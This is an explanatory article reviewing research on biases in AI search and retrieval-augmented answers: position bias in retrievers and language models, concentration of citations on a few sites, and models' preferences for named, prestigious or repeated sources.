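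The results also call for caution because the paper's text and one of its tables don't match. The full model explains 45 per cent of the variation in citations according to the text, but 38.8 per cent according to the table. The text also reports a clear advantage for longer pages, which is not significant in the table. When Moore and Dunne used the associations from the earlier months to predict citations in April 2026, those associations explained only 1.8 per cent of the variation.

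### Retrievers favour the start of a document

The same dataset is weak evidence that AI systems prefer to cite text near the top of a page. Moore and Dunne found the paragraph on each page that best matched the questions, and its median position was 36 per cent of the way down. They conclude that the systems prefer the top third, but that median means more than half of these paragraphs were below the top third. The best-matching paragraph also isn't necessarily the one the system used, and many writers put their main point first, which could explain matches near the top.

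Direct tests of retrievers give better evidence. A dense retriever, a common component of RAG systems, turns the question and each document into its own list of numbers and returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. Because one list represents the whole document, some parts of the text can count for more than others.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, tested ten such models in ten languages. Each question had its answer in one known passage of one document. They compared only documents of similar length, because a passage that comes late usually sits in a long document, which is harder to find in any case. Their measure of bias is:

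position sensitivity = 1 − (score for the worst position ÷ score for the best position)

The retrieval score is higher when the right document appears nearer the top of the results. When the answer was in the least favourable place in a document, the score was on average 18 per cent lower for documents of up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) and 41 per cent lower for documents of about 1,200 to 1,500 words. Most of the models scored highest when the answer was near the start, but one, NV-Embed-v2, scored highest when it was near the end.

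Training data seem to be a major cause of position bias in retrievers. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) generated questions that only the first, middle or last third of a Wikipedia article could answer. They trained eight models on questions about one of these thirds, or on an even mix, with almost the same number of examples each time. All eight favoured whichever part their training had emphasised. When the answer was at the very start, one model scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings. When the answer was far into the text, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. The even mix reduced position sensitivity by 56 to 87 per cent compared with the most skewed training.

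This is stronger evidence than the ChatGPT associations, because Yu and colleagues changed the training data and kept everything else the same. However, the models were small and the questions were artificial. Nobody outside the companies knows which retrievers the commercial services use. Many search systems have a second model that reads the question together with each document and reorders the results. These models seem to be less sensitive to position, but they can't add a page that the first step missed.

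Common benchmarks may help the bias persist. In two of the three standard test collections that Yu and colleagues examined, most answers are near the start of the document. Averaged over all three, models trained on beginnings scored 0.393 and those trained on the even mix scored 0.345, so a developer who picks the retriever with the best benchmark score could end up with the more biased one.

Whether these retrievers find a figure depends a lot on where the writer put it. A news story that opens with "47 per cent of parcels arrived late in the week before Christmas" is easier for them to find than a long report with the annual figure of 12 per cent in a table near the end. If writers tend to lead with their most striking figure, a retriever that favours openings will also favour striking figures, even if it has no preference for large numbers.

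### A few sites get many of the citations

A search can also narrow the evidence by repeatedly returning the same websites. In the ChatGPT traces, repeated runs of a question shared more websites than individual pages, so the search often found different pages on the same sites.

Researchers usually measure this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all sites get equally many citations and approaches 1 if a single site gets them all. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) gives the formula:

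G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of sites) ÷ (2 × U² × x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to site i, U is the number of sites and x̄ is the average number of citations per site. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If four sites have 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations, the sum is 36 and the average is 2.5, so G = 36 ÷ (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.45.

The values below come from two studies of live AI search. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covers four commercial topics, including consumer electronics and telecommunications.

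| System | Allaham and Diakopoulos | *Don't Measure Once* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.648 | 0.684 |
| Gemini | 0.595 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity | 0.563 | 0.671 |
| Copilot | 0.492 | not included |
| Google AI Mode | not included | 0.782 |

ChatGPT's citations are more concentrated than Gemini's in one study and less concentrated in the other, so the choice of questions matters. The Gini index can also be high without a few sites supplying nearly all the citations. Across all four systems in Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit, the index was 0.68, yet the 25 most cited sites received only 23.8 per cent of the citations. The index is high largely because 59.1 per cent of the sites were cited only once.

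Services differ widely in how concentrated their citations are. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten Chinese and American services. The top 20 sites received 20.5 per cent of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8 per cent of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. The services also had few top sites in common. Some of the concentration looks commercial. Sites owned by Baidu received 24.4 per cent of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share from the other services. ByteDance's Doubao cited its owner's sites almost as disproportionately. Liu and colleagues could see only the finished citations, so either the search or the model could be responsible.

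Ordinary search is concentrated too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI services with Google and Bing on almost 56,000 queries. The AI services cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the search engines returned 10.3 on their first page. But the AI services spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites, and 37 per cent of the sites in the study appeared only in AI answers. Only Gemini and Grok, which often cited nothing, showed a statistically clear difference in concentration from both search engines.

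AI search therefore doesn't seem to have made the web more concentrated overall, though each reader sees fewer sources. When an AI service and a search engine returned the same site, it was most often the search engine's first result. Zhang and colleagues did not record what the AI services retrieved but left out, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the model favours the top result or the search puts that result in front of it.

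## Whether the order of documents changes the answer

Researchers give a model the same documents in different orders to find out whether it favours the top result for its position or for its content. If the answer changes more than it does between runs with the same order, the model has a position bias. Order also affects which results a research agent opens, but in the experiments below the model already has every document in its prompt.

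### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a factual question and a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer. The other passages came from a search for the same question, so they looked relevant. The researchers changed the position of the passage with the answer and measured the models' accuracy at each position.

Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the useful passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, and at its lowest was below the 56.1 per cent it scored with no documents. Position also affected accuracy in a simpler test, where the model had to look up one entry in a long list of keys and values. A later blog post, *"Lost in the Middle" Replicates*, repeated the first test on a small Llama 2 model and found a similar dip,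 though its author thought the curve looked more like a Nike swoosh than a U.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the experiment on eight newer models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each prompt held 20 documents, with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for five of the models.

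| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did best when the answer was near either end, but the gaps are small. Each language had 500 questions, so GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English amounts to about ten questions. The best of five scores would also usually beat the worst by a little even if order had no effect.

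The comparison with 2023 somewhat favours the newer models, because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents from the same dataset. Those are easier to ignore than documents on the same topic that lack the figure.

Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models in a mode where they reason at length before answering. Accuracy then varied less with document position, and the researchers call such models "almost immune" to position bias. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4 per cent of these, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting information, and in 27.7 per cent it missed the most relevant document. The remaining cases had no clear explanation.

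### Finding an answer and choosing between answers

These tests hide one correct answer among pages that don't contain it, so they measure whether a model can find the answer. For the shop owner's question, however, all seven pages give an estimate, so the model has to choose between them or combine them.

A model could read every page perfectly but always report the first relevant figure. If a researcher hid one estimate of late orders among 19 pages about volcanoes, this model would find it wherever it was, so its accuracy would be the same at every position. Given all seven estimates, the same model would report 9 per cent or 47 per cent depending only on which page came first. A good score on the first kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the second.

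Li and colleagues' own results suggest that the two tasks differ. In their multiple-choice tests, where the options compete directly, models generally did best when the correct option came first, and they had no similar advantage when it came last. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model's accuracy dropped by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. The examples may have caused part of that drop. With no examples and an instruction to think step by step, the same model's largest gap was 5.1 points.

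### When the documents disagree

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested more directly how models choose between conflicting sources. It used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions.

| Documents in the prompt | Mean accuracy (per cent) |
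|---|---|
| None | 82.4 |
| Correct page only | 91.6 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4 |

Putting the correct page first raised accuracy by 11.1 points on average. Reversing the pages changed 18.6 per cent of answers, with a range from 11.4 to 25.2 per cent across the models. Because there are only two possible answers, these averages also reveal the direction of the changes. Let a be the share of questions where the model sided with whichever page came first, and b the share where it sided with whichever came second:

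a + b = 18.6 and a − b = 11.1, so a ≈ 15 and b ≈ 4

The models gave the same answer to the other 81 per cent of questions whichever order the pages were in. When the order did change the answer, they gave the first page's answer about four times as often as the second's.

A model can be sensitive to order without consistently favouring either position. Qwen3.5-9B had the smallest accuracy gap, 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, but it changed 11.4 per cent of its answers when the pages swapped places. By the same arithmetic, it followed the first page on about 7 per cent of questions and the second on about 5 per cent, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

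A model may be confident in its answer even when that answer depends on the order of the documents. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 1 when the supporting page came first and almost 0 when it came second.

These results may overstate the problem for current search products. The models were small and had to answer in one word without reasoning first. A longer answer could at least report that the pages disagree.

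*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found a smaller order effect, at least for a larger model. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its original view when the page supporting that view came first. Asking the model to reason step by step hardly changed its answers, which seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found. But the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had given an initial answer, so the model may just have justified that answer.

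Document order may matter less for accuracy with real search results, because misleading pages also rank high. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hard distractor" as a passage that doesn't contain the answer but has a more than 80 per cent chance of leading a model to attempt one. With good retrievers, more than 60 per cent of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results.

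When Cuconasu and colleagues placed one useful passage among four weak distractors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.0 to 82.7 per cent, depending on the useful passage's position. When they gave the model the top five passages from a real retrieval system, accuracy was 68.5 per cent in ranked order, 71.3 in reverse order and 71.0 in random order. No arrangement they tried differed significantly from random order. They attribute this to the hard distractors, which also move to the model's favoured positions when the top results are moved there.

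The finding concerns average accuracy on factual questions. If reordering the documents corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the average stays the same, and something close to this happened with Qwen3.5-9B. Two shop owners could still get different answers from the same pages if the pages came in a different order.

### Which passages shape a summary

A summary can use every source and still lean heavily on one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of conflicting passages to summarise and estimated how much each passage contributed. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A passage contributes more if seeing it makes the finished summary more predictable to a separate small language model. With two passages, A and B, the formula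 is:

contribution of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens when the small model sees the passages in brackets. Suppose v is −3.0 with neither passage, −1.6 with A, −2.4 with B and −1.5 with both. Adding A raises v by 1.4 without B and by 0.9 with B, so A contributes the average, 1.15. Adding B raises v by 0.6 without A and by 0.1 with A, so B contributes 0.35. A's share of the total is 77 per cent.

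The next table gives the first passage's share of the total. The "even split" column is 100 divided by the average number of passages, so it is approximate.

| What the passages covered | Even split | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | GPT-OSS-20B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people or things with the same name | 34 | 69.0 | 59.0 | 55.2 |
| One subject at different levels of detail | 19 | 38.4 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
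| Opposing viewpoints | 22 | 35.0 | 47.4 | 46.5 |

In both open models, the first passage still contributed the most after shuffling, so its advantage did not come only from better content. Yang and colleagues report the same tendency in all seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but they ran the shuffling test only on the two open ones.

The shares are estimates, and the small model that produces them may have its own position bias. Human raters agreed only moderately with the method, about as well as they agreed with each other. A large share also doesn't mean that the summary endorsed the passage's claim. A summary that draws on the passages unevenly can still be accurate sentence by sentence. For the opposing viewpoints, the passages supported 92.5 per cent of the claims in GPT-OSS-20B's uneven summaries.

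Summaries of a single document also tend to resemble its beginning most. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on the reviews, the average similarity was 0.848 for the beginning, 0.826 for the middle and 0.825 for the end. Across all the models, similarity was more than 0.05 higher for the beginning than for the middle in 5.94 per cent of summaries.

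This is weaker evidence of bias, because a good summary should resemble the opening if the main point is there. Alessa and colleagues did not rearrange the sources to check. Their figure of 5.94 per cent also includes only the cases where the summary most resembled the beginning, so some of it could be ordinary variation.

### Long inputs can favour the end

The U-shaped curve depends on how much text the model receives. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, compared the length of the input with the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. They placed a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6 and 100 per cent of the window. They tested six open models, whose windows ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Two differences capture the bias at each length:

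advantage of the start = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

advantage of the end = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

When the input filled up to half the context window, models were more accurate if the answer was at the start or end than in the middle, which produces the U-shaped pattern. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to or below that in the middle, while the end kept most of its advantage. This could explain why studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens found the U-shaped pattern and a study with about 100,000 tokens did not. Results from *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, fit this explanation. With up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best on text near the end of the input, and many found an answer more easily in the middle than at the start.

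A typical search answer probably uses little of the model's context window. Twenty-four snippets of about 125 tokens each take up 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2 per cent of a 128,000-token window. A research agent that keeps 20 full pages of 5,000 tokens each would fill 78 per cent. Early documents might have the advantage when the window is mostly empty, and late documents when it is mostly full.

Veseli and colleagues also paired each question that needed inference with a simpler one about a fact stated in the text. When they counted only the cases where the model answered the simpler question correctly, the effect of position on the inference largely disappeared. In these tests, position mattered mainly because it affected whether the model found the facts. The facts did not conflict, so the models never had to choose between them.

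### Estimating a weight for each position

Researchers can also estimate how much influence each position in the list of documents has. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with two equally acceptable answers. One asks for a philosopher whose work had impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the two answers. An answer scores +1 if it names a woman and −1 if it names a man, and the output score is the average over all questions. A second set of questions compares conservative and liberal views in the same way.

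The documents work the same way. The researchers control the mix at each position p, so that Eₚ is +1 if every document there is about a woman, −1 if every one is about a man, and 0 for an even mix. They then fit this equation:

output score = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

The weight wₚ measures how strongly the document at position p shifts the answer towards the side it supports, and L is the model's leaning when the documents balance out. To estimate the weights for five documents, Zhao and colleagues tested all 243 combinations of −1, 0 and +1 and fitted a linear regression to the outputs.

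Suppose a model reads two documents, with weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2, and L = −0.1. If the document about a woman always comes first, the output score is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.2. Reversing the order gives −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.4, so the same two documents produce mostly men instead of mostly women. If the weights were equal, both orders would give −0.1.

The four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, weighted document positions quite differently. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on early documents, Mistral on both early and late ones, and Qwen on all positions about equally. On gender, Qwen gave more weight to later documents. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. With five documents on gender, some positions had negative weights, so a document about a woman in one of those positions made the model slightly more likely to name a man.

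The equation adds the documents' effects together, an assumption that worked well in most settings. It predicted the results for combinations left out of the fitting in 17 of 24 settings. It fitted worst for Gemma with five documents on gender, explaining only 40 per cent of the variation, perhaps because Gemma often refused to answer.

### Where the bias might come from

Order effects may come partly from how language models process text. Most use causal attention, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The first document can therefore affect how the model represents every later one, but not the reverse. Models also tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* links this tendency to order effects. In a search prompt, though, those tokens may be instructions rather than the first document.

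Positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the input, could favour the end instead. In several common schemes, attention tends to weaken with distance, and many prompts put the question after the documents, so the last document is closest to the question. This fits the advantage of late text in long inputs, but the length experiments didn't change the encoding, so they can't show that the encoding was the cause.

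Causal attention and positional encoding can't fully explain the effect of document order, because the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested all use causal attention and the same general type of positional encoding, yet they weighted the positions differently. Qwen's pattern even changed between the topics of politics and gender.

Yang and colleagues looked for the bias in two open models. They recorded each model's internal activity after it read each passage alone and again after it read them all together. If the model used the passages evenly, the combined activity should be near the average of the separate ones. The combined activity was skewed towards that of the first passage at every layer, which suggests that the bias arises before the model starts writing.

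They then nudged the activity back towards the average while the model wrote. On opposing viewpoints, Llama-3.1-8B's imbalance score fell from 36.9 to 27.7, where 0 means equal contributions. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell less, from 34.5 to 32.0, and its summaries became slightly less balanced when the passages differed in detail. The improvements suggest that this activity affects the balance of a summary. But prompts with one passage and prompts with several differ in more than position, so the nudge may have changed other things too. Yang and colleagues call the bias architectural, but training could have produced the same internal pattern.

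Training text is a plausible cause because news stories, abstracts and encyclopedia articles usually lead with their main point. A model trained on them could learn to treat early text as more important. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes a related cause, that training on long texts doesn't teach models that any position can hold crucial information. The paper's remedy was to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions whose answers lay in short segments of texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model lost much less information from the middle.

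Training can therefore reduce the bias, whatever caused it. Yu and colleagues' retrievers provide more direct evidence that training text creates the bias, because they favoured whichever part of a document their training questions had emphasised. But retrievers only match documents to questions, and a model that writes answers may not learn the same habit from text that leads with its main point.

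## Whether well-known and widely repeated sources win

Well-known sites often rank high in search results, so a model may cite them because of their position, their content or their name. An experiment that tests the effect of the name has to keep position and content the same. Song and colleagues tried to do this with live search results, while other teams used invented facts and sources.

### Rating sources in a live search

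Song and colleagues had 12 models act as assistants for shopping, booking hotels and finding research papers. The models handled 4,822 requests, such as one for a budget hotel in Madrid. For each request, a model wrote a search query, received up to ten results and selected as many as it judged suitable. It saw each result's title, snippet and web address but couldn't open the page.

A site could win often just because its results fit the requests better. To account for this, a separate model checked which requirements each result met, without seeing the site's name or address. The researchers then paired results from different sites that appeared in the same list and met the same requirements.

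To control for position, they ran each list in every rotation. In a list of ten, each new run moved the last result to the top and the others down one place, so after ten runs each result had been in each position once. If a model selected the Walmart result when Walmart was third but not the eBay result when eBay was third, Walmart won the comparison. If the model selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

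A site's win rate also depends on its opponents. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each site's strength from all its comparisons, much as a chess rating takes account of who a player has faced. For two sites with strengths a and b, the three outcomes have chances in these proportions:

first site wins : second site wins : tie = a : b : ν√(ab)

Here ν controls how common ties are. An average site has a strength of 1, so a site with strength a gets this score against it:

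preference score = (a − 1) ÷ (a + 1 + ν√a)

For example, if a = 4 and ν = 5, the score is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. The model should then select that site's results 20 percentage points more often than an average site's when the results have the same position and meet the same requirements.

### Preferred sites are not always the famous ones

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and they mostly agreed on which. The table shows the lowest and highest scores, in percentage points, that the models gave to some common sites.

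| Site | Type of request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Shopping | −6 | +27 |
| YouTube | Shopping | −35 | −12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology | Research papers | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv | Research papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium | Research papers | −26 | −5 |

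Fame alone can't explain these scores. Almost everyone knows YouTube and Facebook, yet every model avoided them here. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, is little known outside its field, but 8 of the 12 models scored it higher than arXiv, the much larger preprint server.

Some of these preferences are reasonable. The requirements for research papers never included "is a paper", because the instructions for writing those requirements treated every result as a paper. A Medium blog post could therefore tie with a published paper on the same topic, and an assistant asked to find papers should prefer the paper. Differences between similar sites are harder to justify. All 12 models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia.

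Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other, counting only comparisons in which the model selected just one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site, the model chose the worse result 68 per cent of the time in the median case. It did so 2 per cent of the time when the sites were swapped and 19 per cent of the time when both sites were neutral.

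The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the names caused it. Preferred sites may have more informative snippets, or differ in other ways that the requirements didn't account for.

### Hiding and swapping the names

To test the effect of sites' names, the researchers replayed the searches of 11 models with the names and web addresses hidden. Restoring the names and addresses raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of dispreferred sites by 5.9. Most of the change came from the web address alone. Among the most common sites, the median score was +15 for preferred sites and −18 for dispreferred ones. Those medians cover a different set of sites, so the comparison is rough, but names and addresses seem to account for only part of the preference.

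In a second experiment, models chose between two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a disfavoured site. The researchers then swapped only the sites' names and addresses. Every model, in every area, chose the same text more often under the preferred name. The median difference was about 40 percentage points for shopping, 14 for research papers and 12 for hotels. A 40-point difference means a model chose a product about 70 per cent of the time under the preferred name and 30 per cent under the other.

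The effect on shopping may be so large because the two products gave the models little else to base a choice on. For instance, when a snippet didn't give a price, some models justified choosing their preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap.

The brand named on a page also affects how models rank it. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked four models to rank five product pages for each of 24 shopping questions from the Italian market. When they replaced the real brand on one page with an invented one and kept the facts the same, the page fell in the ranking. Rewriting the text as marketers recommend for AI search made almost no difference. The result shows a barrier for new companies, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong, since a cautious shopper might also mark down an unfamiliar brand.

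Academic prestige has a similar effect. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models a research question and ten papers, and asked for the best one. They then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between prominent and obscure papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The recommendation changed in 39 per cent of cases, usually to a paper with more prestigious details, although two thirds of the prompts told the model to ignore prestige. Some of the changes may be random, because the models ran at default settings and could have answered the same prompt differently a second time.

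In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues also estimated how much each detail mattered, with weights that add up to 1. The journal or conference had a weight of 0.35, the paper's citation count 0.14 and the authors' institutions 0.03. The authors' own citation records made up the remaining 0.48. A high citation count helped a paper, but less than a prestigious journal or conference did.

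### When sources contradict each other

In these experiments, the models chose between products or between papers. But the sources for the shop owner's question give different answers, and the model has to choose which to use.

Schuster and colleagues tested this with facts about fictional people, buildings and companies, so that no model could know the answer from training. Each prompt had two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The researchers first asked for the fact without naming any sources, then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry or a private individual. They measured how far this changed the probability of an answer:

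source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

If a registry supports A and a private individual supports B, naming the two sources might raise the model's probability of choosing A from 50 to 62 per cent. The preference for the registry would then be 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and presented the tables in both orders.

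All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government bodies first and newspapers second, above private individuals and social media users. Eleven models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the same number did so when the prompt also let them say the question couldn't be answered.

This experiment also provides some of the best evidence that fame matters. The models tended to believe invented newspapers with a higher circulation and invented social media accounts with more followers. The models could not have known these sources already, so the stated audience size probably caused the preference. But Khan and colleagues found that some models preferred news sources with fewer followers. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured higher follower counts when it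 chose between articles.

Outlet names also affect which real news stories models choose. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events, each with one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, while smaller models chose more evenly. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices followed the names, so models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

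### When a known name is good evidence

It often makes sense for a model to use a source's name. Schuster and colleagues' tables gave it no other information to judge by, and a civil registry is more likely to have someone's date of birth right than a stranger on social media. In the live searches, too, sites whose results met more requirements tended to have higher preference scores, so the names carried some information about quality.

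A source's name is most useful when better evidence is missing. Suppose a shop owner reads that 15 per cent of orders arrive late according to a national statistics office, but 47 per cent according to a blog, and neither explains its method. The owner should probably trust the statistics office. If the owner then learns that the blog tracked two million parcels while the office surveyed 400 shops, the methods should matter more than the names. By this standard, a model makes a mistake when it picks a hotel because a familiar site lists it, even though another hotel meets more of the user's requirements.

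Expertise in one subject is also weak evidence of expertise in another, and the models that Khan and colleagues tested often chose sources accordingly. One model chose the retailer Best Buy 97 per cent of the time when its name was on electronics, but only 51 per cent when it was on groceries. But there were odd exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation.

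Models can also fail to recognise a source they would otherwise favour. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53 per cent when given its X handle. Mistaking another source for a trusted one is a security risk, because someone could deliberately choose a similar name or address.

### Famous papers from memory

People often claim that language models favour sources that many others cite or link to. The clearest support comes from references that models write from memory. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on topics in four fields, from structural engineering to biomedicine, and checked the references against three databases. The median citation count of the real papers ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100.

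None of the models could search. Naser states that the references came from the models' memory alone and that systems with search would probably behave differently. The study therefore can't show which papers models would pick from a list of search results.

The comparison also exaggerates the bias, because the prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" or "the most significant recent advances". A good librarian would answer such a request with papers cited far more than the median. A fairer test would ask for papers that answer a specific question, without mentioning importance. The counts also leave out references that Naser could not match to a real paper, which made up 11.4 to 56.8 per cent of the total, depending on the model.

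*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models generated reference lists that strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues.

 summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which the reference lists that models generated strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues.

### Smaller sites in live search

The pattern looks different when models search the web. Zhang and colleagues looked up the cited sites in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity, and concluded that every AI service except ChatGPT tends to cite less popular sites than Google and Bing return. Their figures support this more clearly for Google than for Bing.

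| Service | Median rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 |
| Google | 746 | 41,428 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Bing | 2,412 | 48,125 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 |

Five of the six AI services have a higher median rank than Google, so the typical site they cite is less popular. Only three have a higher median than Bing, and Grok's is only slightly higher. Gemini and Copilot are the only two that clearly cite less popular sites than both search engines on either measure.

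Other comparisons with Google mostly agree. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that ordinary Google results included a larger share of popular sites than Gemini or AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's results) did. The difference can be small. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), 23.3 per cent of the sites in AI Overviews were outside the million most popular, compared with 21.2 per cent in the ordinary results.

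Less popular sites aren't necessarily less reliable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1, and those in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the other results on the same pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that Google's AI summaries link more to Wikipedia and US government sites than standard results do. Wikipedia is popular, while many government pages get little traffic, so a preference for official or reference sites could raise or lower the popularity figures. Zhang and colleagues used a different credibility rating, which covers mainly news sites, and found no overall advantage for AI services.

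### How both findings can hold

Naser compared papers with the median paper in their field, while Zhang and colleagues compared websites with those in Google and Bing results, which already favour popular sites. A service can therefore cite less popular sites than Google does and still strongly favour popular sites compared with the web as a whole. Even the median site Copilot cites is among the 4,000 most popular in the ranking.

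Citations to a paper and visits to a website also measure different things. A paper with three citations may be on arXiv, which has many visitors, and a classic paper may be on a small university site.

Searching can also bring in pages that a model would never have produced from memory. Suppose a search returns 2 pages from famous sites and 18 from obscure ones, and the model cites half of the famous pages and a sixth of the obscure ones. Three of its four citations then go to obscure sites, although each famous page in the results was three times as likely to be cited as each obscure one.

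Research on scientists' reading fits this account. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that people who used AI-assisted Bing search came across references with fewer citations. Scientists who adopted language models also cited work that was no more highly cited than the work other scientists cited. These findings are more comparable to those on remembered references because they count citations to papers, though the scientists made the final choice of what to cite.

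Web search doesn't always remove the advantage of well-known brands. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from three AI services, with web search on and off. The 20% of brands that people googled most received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand. Popular brands had an advantage without search, and turning search on did not reduce it. This part of the study could not rule out that some of them were cited more because their products are better.

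### Repetition can outweigh a better source

A claim can also become prominent because many pages repeat it. Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could overcome the models' preference for government sources. One table came from a government body and a conflicting one from social media. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preference changed.

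| Support for the social media claim | Average change (points) | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 | Government |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

The first two rows contain the same evidence, since two users support the claim in both. Printing the table a second time changed the result by almost 28 points. Attributing the second copy to a different user, which is the only real sign of extra support, added about 4 points. The models seemed to respond mostly to how often the text appeared. They were open models that had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so current search products may handle repetition better.

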